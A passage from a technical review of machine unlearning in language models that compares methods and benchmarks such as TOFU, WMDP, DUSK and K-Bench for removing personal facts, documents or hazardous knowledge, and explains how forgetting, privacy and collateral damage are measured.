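| NPO | 0.27 → 0.33 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.00 → 0.07 | 0.00 → 0.07 |
| OBLIVIATE | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.05 → 0.21 | 0.81 → 0.82 |

OBLIVIATE's rise from 0.08 to 0.92 is the most striking evidence for better data, but it occurred only when two authors were removed. When 20 were removed, OBLIVIATE scored 0.81 on the official pairs, and the rewordings made almost no difference. It is unclear why the official pairs were inadequate for two or ten authors but nearly sufficient for 20. Rewordings helped consistently, but usually by a small amount, and no other method gained more than 0.13.

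RMU scored 0.77 on TOFU despite its failures on bioS and SUITE, partly because TOFU never requires a method to keep one fact about an author and forget another. RMU can make all the activations about two authors alike without losing anything the benchmark measures, provided it leaves the other 198 authors alone. Its utility score of 0.64 was close to the best. TOFU's forget set also consists entirely of fixed-format questions about known people, so a method that reacts to their names would do better on it than on SUITE's reverse questions.

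The statistical test contributes too. Forget quality comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With two authors and 40 questions, the gap has to exceed about 0.30 to be significant at the 5% level. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a gap of about 0.10 is enough. RMU's score falls to zero for 10 and 20 authors. RMU may do worse on larger requests, but the same imperfection would also be easier to detect.

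### How the model learned the fact

The company can choose its forget set, but it can no longer change how the original training text presented the facts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri tested whether that presentation affects unlearning. They rewrote the facts from TOFU and the facts about the 100 invented people from the earlier deep unlearning experiments in different ways, then fine-tuned separate models on each version. They then tried to remove the facts with gradient ascent and with *task vectors*. The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set, measures how its parameters moved, and shifts the original model's parameters in the opposite direction.

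Wu and colleagues first varied how many ways the training text worded each fact. Forgetting became harder when the facts to be forgotten had three wordings each and the others had one, and easier when this was reversed. Forgetting was more selective when every fact had three wordings than when every fact had one. The researchers suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more organised form, which makes them easier to remove separately.

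Next they varied the passages. In one version, each passage was a continuous biography, which might begin "Richard Perry, born in 1956 in Maryland, works as an airline pilot" and then cover his wife, children and parents. In another, the passage listed the facts in separate sentences. To measure the result, they increased the strength of unlearning and plotted the knowledge that remained outside the target against the knowledge that remained inside it. An area of 0.5 under this curve means both disappear at the same rate, so the method isn't selective at all, and a larger area means it is more selective.

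The 2025 version of *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, also by Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, gives these results for Llama2-7B, using forget sets with several new wordings of each fact:

| How the training text presented the facts | What the model had to forget | Gradient ascent | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact per text | 100 scattered facts | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Flowing biographies | 100 scattered facts | 0.49 | 0.56 |
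| Flowing biographies | Everything about 12 people | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Biographies with one fact per sentence | 100 scattered facts | 0.60 | 0.69 |

When the model had learned from biographies written in continuous prose, gradient ascent could not selectively remove scattered facts. Removing everything about 12 people was easier, even though it involved a similar number of facts. This gives practical support to the entity-level view, since the company may find it easier to remove Morvand altogether than to remove only her phone number from a profile that also describes her work.

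The last row weakens that conclusion, because putting each fact in its own sentence helped more than enlarging the request to whole people. This was also true of the two other models in the 2025 version. So the number of facts requested, or the level they are classified at, may matter less than whether the facts to forget shared sentences with the facts to keep in training.

Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could prepare for later requests by paraphrasing their fine-tuning data and separating sensitive details from the rest. This would be practical for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records, but much harder for trillions of words of web text. The experiments also did not include RMU, and they used facts that the models had recently learned in fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues, and Deeb and Roger, found that such facts behave differently from knowledge acquired in the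 original training.

### Single scientific claims

Scientific claims that turn out to be wrong are a useful test of fact-level unlearning for knowledge that a model acquired in its original training. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 438 claims from computer science and medical papers in a public collection used to train the OLMo models. Of these claims, 141 come from papers that journals later retracted.

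The researchers wrote up to eight questions about each claim, in four formats such as true/false and fill-in-the-blank, and kept only those that OLMo-3-7B could answer consistently. They split the questions into two sets covering the same claims. If a method trains on the first set and really removes a claim, the model should also fail the questions about that claim in the second set.

The table shows the percentage of exact answers before and after training on the first set.

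| Model, claims and method | First set, used in unlearning | Second set, same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, computer science, gradient difference | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 | 58.8 → 56.4 |
| OLMo, medicine, gradient difference | 78.6 → 35.8 | 66.0 → 61.1 | 58.8 → 57.2 |
| OLMo, retracted papers, gradient difference | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
| Llama 3, medicine, NPO with a retain loss | 71.9 → 26.7 | 56.5 → 15.4 | 64.8 → 47.3 |
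| Llama 3, retracted papers, NPO with a retain loss | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 64.8 → 51.1 |

OLMo lost many of the answers it was trained to forget but could still answer most other questions about the same claims. The separation was less clear when Paul and colleagues reversed the question sets for the retracted papers. Gradient difference then lowered accuracy on the questions not used in training from 87.9% to 54.9%.

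With Llama 3, NPO's effect did reach the second set, but the MMLU score fell by about 14 to 17 points, so some of the apparent forgetting of claims may have been wider damage to the model. Scores on the retain questions, which came from the same papers and the papers they cite, mostly held steady or improved, so a company that checked only those questions would have missed the drop in MMLU.

If the data explanation is right, forgetting fails to transfer because the forget set contains too few kinds of question. Paul and colleagues also looked more closely at individual cases and found that more paraphrases tended to strengthen forgetting. SUITE shows that a broader forget set can extend forgetting to indirect questions absent from training. But nobody has shown that the same approach would remove a scientific claim, which may be harder to remove because other papers repeat it, build on it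 or assume it.

### Weighing the method against the data

Changing one factor at a time gives a rough idea of how much each explanation accounts for. On the WMDP biology questions, the three methods' scores differed by less than four points when all used the official forget set, but RMU's score varied by almost 44 points depending on the forget set. For this field, the choice of forget set mattered far more than the choice among these methods.

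For the *Challenger* facts, the_method and the training data mattered more equally. Leaving out RMU, the share of facts that remained recoverable ranged from 4% to 96% across methods after the narrow training, and from 0% to 36% with SUITE's data. Better data therefore removed much of the difference between methods, but PDU still lagged behind and RMU did not improve at all. A good method could also make up for some missing data, as JensUn++ left only 4% of the facts recoverable after training on direct questions alone. However, it also removed every fact about the shuttle that it should have kept, so its forgetting could generalise from a narrow forget set but did not stop at a boundary the data left unstated.

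Neither pair of results measures the difficulty that PINT addresses. On bioS, RMU had examples of exactly what to forget and what to keep, yet it removed most of both. Better examples of the same kind seem unlikely to correct a loss function that makes different activations alike. If the request is to remove Morvand's phone number and keep her professional record, the method therefore limits the company more than the data does, and the company would have to choose a selective method before better data could help much.

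These comparisons mix differences in level with differences in models, facts and tests. A cleaner experiment would use the same people and questions at both levels and change only which facts the model must forget. FAME, from Savelli and colleagues, has this structure. It contains facts about fictional actors, including phone numbers, addresses and e-mail addresses. Its entity-based split removes all the facts about an actor, while its topic-based split removes only some of them. The experiments of Wu and colleagues suggest that the topic-based split should be harder for a model that learned the facts from continuous biographies.

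FAME has only one question-answer pair for each fact, and the question always contains the person's full name. A method that reacts to names could therefore do well on the entity-based split, as RMU did with two TOFU authors, even if the model still reveals the facts when a question describes the person without naming them.

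## Which measure of success fits which level

Researchers use four standards to judge whether an unlearning method worked: the unlearned model matches the retrained reference, scores no better than chance on a test, reveals none of the forgotten information under any question, or refuses to answer. A model can meet some of these standards and fail others.

| Level | Standard that fits best | Usual test | Typical error |
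|---|---|---|---|
| Record-level | Match the retrained reference | Forget quality or membership inference | Reading a high p-value from a small test as proof of a match |
| Fact-level | Reveal nothing under any question | Several questions about each fact | Reporting an average, which hides facts that leak in only one way |
| Entity-level | Reveal nothing under any question, or refuse if the person only wants the model to stop answering | Questions that name the person and questions that only describe them | Taking a refusal as evidence that the knowledge has gone |
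| Domain-level | Fall to chance | Multiple-choice questions | Taking a low score as evidence that nobody can bring the knowledge back |

### TOFU's comparison with the retrained reference

The reference standard comes from work on unlearning listed records. It assumes that someone can identify the records and has the resources to retrain the model without them, which TOFU makes possible. TOFU's score for forgetting, *forget quality*, takes two steps to calculate.

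The first step measures how strongly a model prefers the truth. For each question $q$, Maini and colleagues take a reworded correct answer $\tilde a$ and five wrong answers $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_5$ in the same form. If the correct answer gives Carmen Montenegro's genre as historical fiction, a wrong one might say romance. The *truth ratio* is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

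where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents turn each probability into an average per token, so that a long answer doesn't look unlikely just because it is long. The correct answer is a rewording because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the original wording.

Suppose the correct answer scores 0.6 and the wrong ones average 0.15. The ratio of the wrong-answer average to the correct answer's score is 0.25, so the model favours the correct answer. If all the answers score 0.2 after unlearning, the ratio is 1 and the model favours none of them. If the method lowers the correct answer's score to 0.02 and leaves the others at 0.2, the ratio is 10 and the model is biased against the correct answer.

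The second step compares the unlearned model with the reference. For each model, let $F(x)$ be the share of forget-set questions with a truth ratio of at most $x$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{unlearned}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x) \right|.$$

If 60% of the unlearned model's ratios lie below some value and only 45% of the reference's do, the gap there is 0.15. Forget quality is the p-value of this gap, which is roughly the probability that a gap at least as large would arise by chance if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. With $n$ questions for each model, the formula that Maini and colleagues use works out as

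$$p = 2e^{-nD^2},$$

with a maximum of 1. A gap of 0.15 then gives very different scores depending on the size of the request:

| Authors removed | Questions | Gap | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.15 | 0.0002 |

The first result looks like excellent forgetting and the last like a clear failure, although both models differ from their references by the same amount. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and a small test misses many differences. The p-value isn't the probability that a model matches its reference. To show that they match, a tester has to choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and then show that the real gap is smaller.

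Maini and colleagues give several reasons for the comparison. They avoid raw probabilities because two models that never saw the forgotten authors can assign different probabilities if they trained from different random seeds. Comparing only averages would miss other differences between the distributions. The truth ratio can also detect when a model refuses to answer but still ranks the truth above the alternatives. In their checks, reference models trained on different shares of the authors were hard to tell apart, with p-values from 0.77 to 0.99 on the forget questions. A model trained on every author differed from the reference with a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-19}$.

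They also acknowledge that a model that produces random words may score well on forget quality. If it gives the right and wrong answers similar, very low probabilities, it can have the same truth ratios as the reference. They therefore report forget quality beside *model utility*, the harmonic mean of nine scores on material the model should keep. This kind of average falls close to zero if any one of the scores does.

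When nobody can build a reference, a tester can compare the forgotten examples with similar examples that the model has never seen. Di, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, consider a classifier to have unlearned the examples when an auditor using membership inference cannot tell the two groups apart. They argue that this is better than measuring accuracy on the forget set, because some examples are easy or hard to classify whether or not the model trained on them. They also train the model to defeat the auditor during unlearning, so the result depends on the auditor, and the model may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

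### Forgetting too much

An unlearned model can differ from the reference because it still knows too much or because it has become unusually ignorant. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, provide a good example of the second problem. They taught models the birth dates, addresses, occupations and employers of 5,000 invented people, then tried to remove 1,000 of the people. The reference had trained only on the other 4,000. These are some of their results for Mistral-7B:

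| Measure | Before unlearning | Gradient difference | NPO | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the forgotten facts | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Correct answers with four options | 100% | 29% | 40% | 14% |
| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Model utility | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Gradient difference passes two simple tests. The model recalls almost nothing, and its multiple-choice score is close to the 25% expected from guessing. But its AUC, which here rises with familiarity, is only 0.13, so the forgotten text looks unusually unfamiliar, as with MUSE's news articles. An observer could pick it out in 87% of pairs, compared with 54% for the reference. The model's low confidence could therefore reveal that Morvand had asked the company to forget her.

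A model's unusual ignorance matters much less when the subject is virology. The company would probably announce that it had removed the subject, so nobody would learn anything from the ignorance. This is one reason to use the chance standard for virology. The standard also requires no retraining, and a dangerous model fails it even if a retrained one would be equally dangerous.

It does assume that a model without the knowledge would guess evenly among the options, which is often false. The reference in the table got only 14% right, and the references for the two other models scored 11% and 13%, perhaps because the wrong options resembled answers that these models had learned about other people. On WMDP biology, such a model can score above chance because the wording of the options gives clues. Compared with the reference, the gradient difference model showed too much knowledge on the multiple-choice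 test and too little on the membership test.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) show how strongly the choice of measure affects rankings. They used eight methods to remove 20 TOFU authors from a one-billion-parameter model and gave each method three scores from 0 to 1. The forgetting score rises as the model loses the facts. The privacy score measures how closely the model's results on four membership tests match those of the reference model. The utility score covers retained knowledge and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

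| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Rank with privacy | Rank without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1 | 6 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2 | 5 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 3 | 7 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 4 (tied) | 4 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 8 | 1 |
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | – | – |

Removing privacy from the score moves gradient difference from last place to first and SimNPO from first to sixth. Gradient difference and NPO moved the model further from the reference than it was before unlearning, when its privacy score was 0.10.

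In the ranking without privacy, the retrained reference would score about 0.47, below six of the eight methods, because it has "forgotten" much less than they have. A model that never saw the authors can still guess parts of an answer, and methods score higher in this ranking if they remove even that ability. The ranking is therefore a poor guide for the newspaper, whose request the retrained reference satisfies by definition.

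The ranking that includes privacy also has a weakness, because Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings using only forgetting and utility. They left privacy out because a real company would have no reference to tune against. Gradient difference may have done badly on privacy partly because they had selected a version that forgot as much as possible. They warn that how researchers choose settings can change the rankings considerably.

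### Testing the tests

Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures. They trained 30 models on facts about the 20 authors, including paraphrases and biographies, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. A measure's *faithfulness* is the probability that it scores a model trained on the facts higher than one trained without them.

They then took about 400 unlearned models and, for each measure, kept those that had passed it and were still useful. In one test, they stored these models' parameters less precisely, which shouldn't bring back any knowledge. In another, they briefly trained the models on the forgotten facts and compared each with a reference model that received the same training. A perfect result for a measure on any of these tests is 1. If the unlearned model's score rises twice as much as the reference's after training, the measure gets 0.5 for that model, since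 it had apparently failed to detect some remaining knowledge.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Less precise storage | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE (overlap in words) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference from the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

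*Extraction strength*, the best overall, measures how little of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest exactly. If it needs the first five tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is $1 - 5/20 = 0.75$. Of the measures shown, ROUGE did worst on faithfulness. Membership inference separated the two groups of trained models well, but its result for an unlearned model often changed when Dorna and colleagues stored the parameters less precisely.

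The truth ratio had the highest faithfulness and the lowest relearning score in this table. Unlike TOFU's version, the one used here divides the probability of the correct answer by the combined probability of the correct and incorrect answers. Forget quality itself was not rated.

Each of the 60 models in the faithfulness test was trained on either all of the authors' facts or none of them. A measure could separate these two groups perfectly and still fail to detect that an unlearned model had kept a few facts, which is the case that matters most to someone like Morvand.

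### Average leaks and worst cases

Suppose a tester checks 20 facts about Morvand and asks about each in three ways, with a direct question, a reverse question and an indirect one. Six of the facts leak, each in exactly one of the three ways. The average leak is

$$\frac{6}{20 \times 3} = 10\%,$$

but the share of facts that the model still reveals is

$$\frac{6}{20} = 30\%.$$

The average would also be 10% if two facts leaked in all three ways, but the model would then reveal only 10% of the facts. The average describes what a casual user gets by asking about each fact once, in a random way, while the share of facts revealed describes what a persistent user gets.

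Morvand should care about the 30% and which six facts it includes. If one of them is her phone number, it doesn't help her that two of the three questions failed to reveal it. SUITE uses this stricter rule, which counts a fact as remembered if any question reveals it.

Neither figure is enough to tell whether the company has met the newspaper's request. A model retrained without the article might reveal the same six facts because it learned them from a conference programme, just as MUSE's retrained model could still answer questions about the deleted books. The newspaper should therefore ask how far the company's model differs from the retrained one. If the 20 items were passages from the article instead of facts, the 30% would be the relevant measure, since every passage the model recites is a copy.

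The safety staff should use the 30% if the questions are open-ended, because someone seeking dangerous information can keep rephrasing. On a multiple-choice test, however, this figure would mislead them. A model that knows nothing and guesses independently among four options gets at least one of three questions right with probability

$$1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58\%.$$

The model would appear to hold more than half the facts. For multiple-choice questions, the staff should compare the average with chance, or with the score of a model trained without the subject.

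Worst-case scores also depend on how many questions the tester asks. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as leaks, and these errors are independent, a fact tested with 45 questions has a 36% chance of appearing to leak even when every answer is harmless. Worst-case scores are comparable only if they come from the same number and kinds of questions.

In their survey, Xu and colleagues set out a general form of the stricter rule. Let $V_{p,a,h}$ measure how much of the target's influence remains on a path $p$, such as a route through the model or a stored memory, under a form of access or attack $a$, at a time $h$ after unlearning. The company may claim success only if

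$$V_{p,a,h} \le \epsilon_p \quad \text{for every } p,\ a \text{ and } h,$$

where $\epsilon_p$ is a limit that it sets beforehand. The model must also stay useful and change little elsewhere. If the company has not run one of the required tests, the claim counts as unsupported. The rule prevents good results on easy questions from hiding one serious leak. It still covers only the paths and attacks that somebody thought to list, so "nothing under any question" in practice means nothing under the questions tried.

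### Small changes to familiar benchmarks

Thaker and colleagues tested how much depends on that list and concluded that common benchmarks are weak measures of progress. Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that they reviewed, 82% evaluated their methods with separate sets of forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. Real questions often involve both kinds of material, so Thaker and colleagues made small, harmless changes that mixed them.

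One test on TOFU put two questions into one prompt, the first about an author to be forgotten and the second about an author to be kept. A retrained model invented an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained to decline questions about the forgotten authors often declined both. ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise forbidden questions and then corrupts the input, also tended to refuse both, but in one example it answered both correctly, revealing information about the forgotten author. Gradient ascent, which had looked weaker when the questions were asked separately, was hardly affected by combining them.

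Replacing one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2" in the general-knowledge questions that accompany WMDP generally made the original model slightly more accurate, since the new option was easy to rule out. After RMU, the same change lowered accuracy by about 28 percentage points, close to the level of guessing. The word "Challenger" had a similar effect on the RMU model on SUITE.

They also found that a trivial program could nearly solve TOFU. It searches each question and answer for a forgotten author's full name and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a refusal. It blocked every forget question in the two smaller tasks and 99.7% in the largest, without blocking any question about the other authors. It missed one pair, which contained only the author's last name. ECO's classifier relied on a different shortcut on WMDP. The testing software began each question with the name of its subject,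 and the names of general-knowledge subjects often included "college". When Thaker and colleagues removed that opening phrase, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing between the two categories.

These results are mainly evidence against scores based on accuracy. The name filter would not get a good forget quality score, because it makes the truth ratio undefined, and Thaker and colleagues accept that a fixed refusal does not match a retrained model. Researchers could also add the paired questions to TOFU, and Thaker and colleagues have published theirs for this purpose. But they doubt that any list of questions can be complete, and recommend formal guarantees wherever privacy is critical.

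They would also reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of specific training examples, and call the removal of a general topic "censorship" or "alignment". By this definition, the safety staff's request is not an unlearning request. Xu and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include removing facts and capabilities. The narrower usage would make it clearer which standard applies, but the staff would still need a test for their task, whatever they called it.

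### Refusals and other places where an answer can appear

The refusal standard suits a company that controls access to its model and mainly wants to stop it from telling users something. Thaker and colleagues partly defend this standard. They note that filters can work better in practice than changing the parameters, and they consider it unclear whether inventing an answer is better than refusing. If Morvand only wants strangers to stop getting her number from the chatbot, a reliable refusal may be enough.

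The standard assumes that users see only the answer and cannot get around the refusal. Yu and colleagues tested a Llama model they had trained to say it didn't know the facts it was meant to forget. When they gave it four options instead of an open question, it chose the right one 95% of the time, compared with 100% before unlearning and 11% for the reference model. Membership inference was as accurate as before unlearning. The model had learned to decline certain questions but retained most of the knowledge.

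K-Bench focuses on *agents*, systems in which a model plans, searches, consults databases and reads the results before it answers. It checks six kinds of text that an agent produces or receives: its reasoning, its tool requests, those requests together with their results, the passages it retrieves, its final answer, and a summary that the tester asks for afterwards. A fact counts as leaked if it appears in any of them, so worst-case scoring applies across kinds of text as well as across questions.

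In one test, the agent could search a database that contained the facts. StaR, a method that filters the model's reasoning, reduced leaks in the final answer from 83% to 46% of questions. The overall leak rate stayed at about 86% because the database's reply still contained the fact. When the facts were in Llama's parameters, the final answer revealed them for 15% of questions before any unlearning, and the answer and summary together revealed them for 68%. The 15% figure is low partly because the agent broke down before answering in nearly half of its runs.

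Whether the database result matters depends on who can see the agent's intermediate text. If users see only the final answer, StaR reduced what they learn, though not to zero. If the intermediate text reaches employees, other programs or saved logs, StaR did not protect the person. The company would do better to delete the database entry.

Yu and colleagues also say that TOFU and MUSE detect no leakage when the facts are in the prompt or a database, while the agent leaks them on 22% to 86% of questions. This result is correct for the model, since its parameters never contained the facts, but it would be a mistake to treat a test of the model as a test of the whole system. Their claim that TOFU counts a refusal as forgetting is too broad, because TOFU's forget quality metric compares the probabilities of answers and does not check for refusals.

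A further problem is that an agent that no longer works leaks nothing. The Llama model trained to say it didn't know broke down in 98% of its runs as an agent, which made its leak rate look excellent. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply three quantities:

$$\text{K-Score} = (1 - \text{leak}) \times (1 - \text{change for retained people}) \times (1 - \text{added breakdowns}).$$

None of the 20 published methods tested demonstrably removed facts from the parameters, and the best method differed for each of the three models. FLAT scored highest on Llama but broke the agent on the other two. On Llama, 16 of the 20 methods counted as breaking the agent, but this overstates the damage because the cut-off was a breakdown rate of 50%, and the agent was already at about that level before unlearning.

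ECO was the only method that passed their test of selective forgetting, with a K-Score above 0.9 on two of the three models. It leaves the parameters unchanged, so it hides the facts without removing them. Each K-Bench question also concerns only one person, so the benchmark would not reveal the weakness that Thaker and colleagues found when they tested ECO with questions about two authors at once.

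## What must be kept at each level

In their survey, Xu and colleagues treat what to forget and what to keep as parts of a single request, so whoever authorises a removal must also say what to preserve. If the model forgets the newspaper's article, it should still know what other documents report about Morvand. If it forgets only her phone number, it should still know where she works. If it forgets everything about her, it should still know about her co-authors. And if it forgets virology, it should still be able to tell a nurse how vaccines work.

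A company can check general ability with a standard test. Damage to knowledge just outside the target is harder to notice and tends to be much worse.

### What a deleted document shares with others

Most of the facts in a newspaper article also appear somewhere else. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this overlap. It describes 120 invented professors in five documents, each in its own style, such as a career timeline, an interview or a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12 who appear nowhere else. One document is the forget set and the other four are the retain set.

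Let $K_f$ be the knowledge in the deleted document and $K_r$ the knowledge in the other four. The model should lose $K_f \setminus K_r$, the facts about the 12 professors found only in the deleted document. It should keep $K_f \cap K_r$, the facts about the 60 shared professors, but should no longer recite the deleted document's wording of them.

Jeung and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on all five documents and tested nine unlearning methods, five of which are shown in the table. The first three columns give the overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 100, and the last gives the average over six general benchmarks.

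| Model | Only in the deleted document | Shared | Only in the other documents | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient difference | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
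| Task vectors | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

Retraining separates the two kinds of knowledge almost perfectly, and none of the nine methods came close. RMU kept shared facts best but still lost about a quarter of its score on them, and it also left the most knowledge that it should have removed. General ability changed little in most cases, so a company that looked only at the last column would have missed the problem.

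The stopping rule produced some of this damage. Jeung and colleagues stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left the score in the third column below 70, so every method had to do some harm before they measured it. Methods that change the model in large steps could also overshoot the threshold. Gradient ascent ended at 52.5 and NPO at 69.6, and this difference makes a ranking of the methods unreliable.

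A comparison within each model is safer. Under eight of the nine methods, the shared facts lost more points than the facts found only in the retained documents, even though the model had seen the shared facts in five versions. Under RMU, the two losses were about equal. The shared professors make up 60 of the 72 professors in the forget set, so an algorithm that trains on the whole document is mostly working against facts that it should keep.

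One remedy is to train on less of the document. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) applies the forget loss only to selected tokens and reports that this preserves much more of the retain set. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) selects tokens by entropy, which is high when the model considers many continuations possible. In "Morvand runs a laboratory in Tromsø", many towns could follow "in", while "a" is easy to predict after "runs" and carries no information about her. Selecting by entropy protects ordinary grammar but probably not shared facts, since the town's name is just as informative when her university's website also gives it.

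Near-copies complicate this further. Suppose the profile took two sentences from a press release that is still in the training data. A retrained model might still recite them, so the newspaper could not object if the company's model did the same. DUSK does not test this case, because its documents present the shared facts in different styles.

### When a fact has a second source

Under DUSK's rule, the model should keep a fact if any retained document supports it. This seems right for the newspaper, because copyright generally protects an article's wording and not the facts it reports, and a model that had never trained on the article would know those facts anyway.

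The rule gives the wrong answer for Morvand. The attributes of DUSK's professors include an e-mail address, an office number and a religion, and a method scores lower if it removes these from the shared profiles. If one of the professors had asked the company to erase their personal data, removing them would be the goal. Morvand's phone number is still her personal data even if a conference programme prints it.

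A second source can still matter when a person asks for their data to be removed, but the reason the data was published matters more than the number of copies. If her university lists an office number so that students can reach her, the company has a fair argument for keeping it. The argument is much weaker for a private number that the conference organisers printed by mistake.

The safety staff have the least reason to care whether a second source contains the same information, because two paragraphs on cell entry are as useful to an attacker in a textbook as in a newspaper. But removing an explanation from the model achieves little if every university library has it.

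DUSK therefore measures success at the newspaper's request, and a model that scores well on it could still fail Morvand's. Xu and colleagues' survey handles this by having each request specify which influence is forbidden and which reuse is permitted. The company cannot work this out from the training data, because the same two documents can support either answer.

### Other facts about the same person

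When the target is one fact, the most closely related facts are the others about the same person. These are easily lost, as the university majors were when RMU was applied to bioS. Wu and colleagues had trouble separating facts from the same passage even with gradient difference, which uses a retain set. Supplying examples of Morvand's professional record may therefore not be enough to preserve it.

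Some neighbouring facts should also be removed, because someone could deduce the target from them. For example, suppose the target is a woman's phone number, and the model has learned that every phone number in her department ends with the person's room number. Keeping her room number would then reveal part of her phone number.

A single fact also has neighbours unrelated to the person. A question asking for the phone number of a hospital in Tromsø, for example, has the same form as the one the company wants to block.

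### Questions with the same form

When a model is made to forget a whole person, researchers usually check whether it still knows about that person's relatives and colleagues, or about people in the same profession. The ELUDe dataset, from *Opt-Out* (2024), covers the first kind of neighbour. It has 20 targets and 144 neighbours, with 15,651 questions to forget and 90,954 to retain. Bushipaka and colleagues list a third kind, which they credit to Chang and Lee's *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (2025). These are questions with the same sentence structure as the forget set, whoever they are about.

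To find such questions, Chang and Lee replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and compared what was left:

$$\text{similarity}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{\text{edits needed to turn } s_1' \text{ into } s_2'}{\text{length of the longer one}},$$

where $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ are the masked questions. "When was Ilka Morvand born?" and "When was Michael Tippett born?" both become "When was X born?", so their similarity is 1. Chang and Lee counted questions as similar from 0.75 upwards and as different at 0.4 or below.

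Knowledge of ten famous people was removed from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four methods, with the settings adjusted so that each method removed roughly the same amount. The table shows how much of its original score each group of neighbours lost.

| Method | Related people | Same profession | Same sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
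| Training to answer "I don't know" | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Training to prefer a refusal | 76% | 70% | 82% |

The third column is the highest in every row, but the large losses in all three groups may matter more. People related to the target did not do consistently better or worse than people who only shared the target's profession.

Chang and Lee then tested whether the subject of a question mattered when its form stayed the same. If closeness to the target caused the damage, questions about people should have lost the most. After gradient ascent they lost 51%, while questions of the same form lost 84% when they were about companies and 83% when they were about products. The model started with less knowledge of companies and products, so that knowledge may have been easier to damage.

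Their explanation is that similarly built questions share much of the same machinery in the model. As they ran gradient ascent on one group of questions, the gradients for other questions of that form grew faster than those for differently built ones. When they paraphrased the test questions, the similar group still lost 56% after gradient ascent, against 49% for the others, so the model had not just learned to react to exact wording.

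Chang and Lee report the same pattern on TOFU, but their detailed figures show the opposite for three of the four methods. After gradient ascent, for example, the questions with similar structure lost 35% and the questions about other authors lost 42%. Two columns may have been swapped, but the figures as printed do not support the claim.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also supports the general idea. It finds that when someone trains a model further on harmless text, text with a similar structure brings forgotten answers back even if it concerns a different topic. Rewriting the forget questions in varied structures before unlearning made the answers less likely to return and reduced the damage to other knowledge. For Morvand, this suggests that a forget set of twenty questions beginning "Where did" or "When was" would be a poor choice, because the model would also forget strangers' birthdays.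 It is unknown whether a forget set of ordinary prose has the same effect.

### Ordinary science next to a dangerous field

A field of knowledge has many closely related topics, and many people depend on them. If the company removes expert virology, the model should still be able to tell a medical student how a virus is classified or how a diagnostic test works. MMLU, the usual check for damage with WMDP, has few questions this close to the removed knowledge.

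Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) wrote a test for this area in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. They had GPT-5.2 sort the hazardous WMDP questions into 25 topics for biology and 25 for cybersecurity, then write four harmless expert-level questions on each topic, for a total of 100 per field. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Related subjects" are the parts of MMLU nearest to the field, such as high-school and college biology.

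| Model and field | Method | Hazardous questions | MMLU | Related subjects | Harmless questions near the target |
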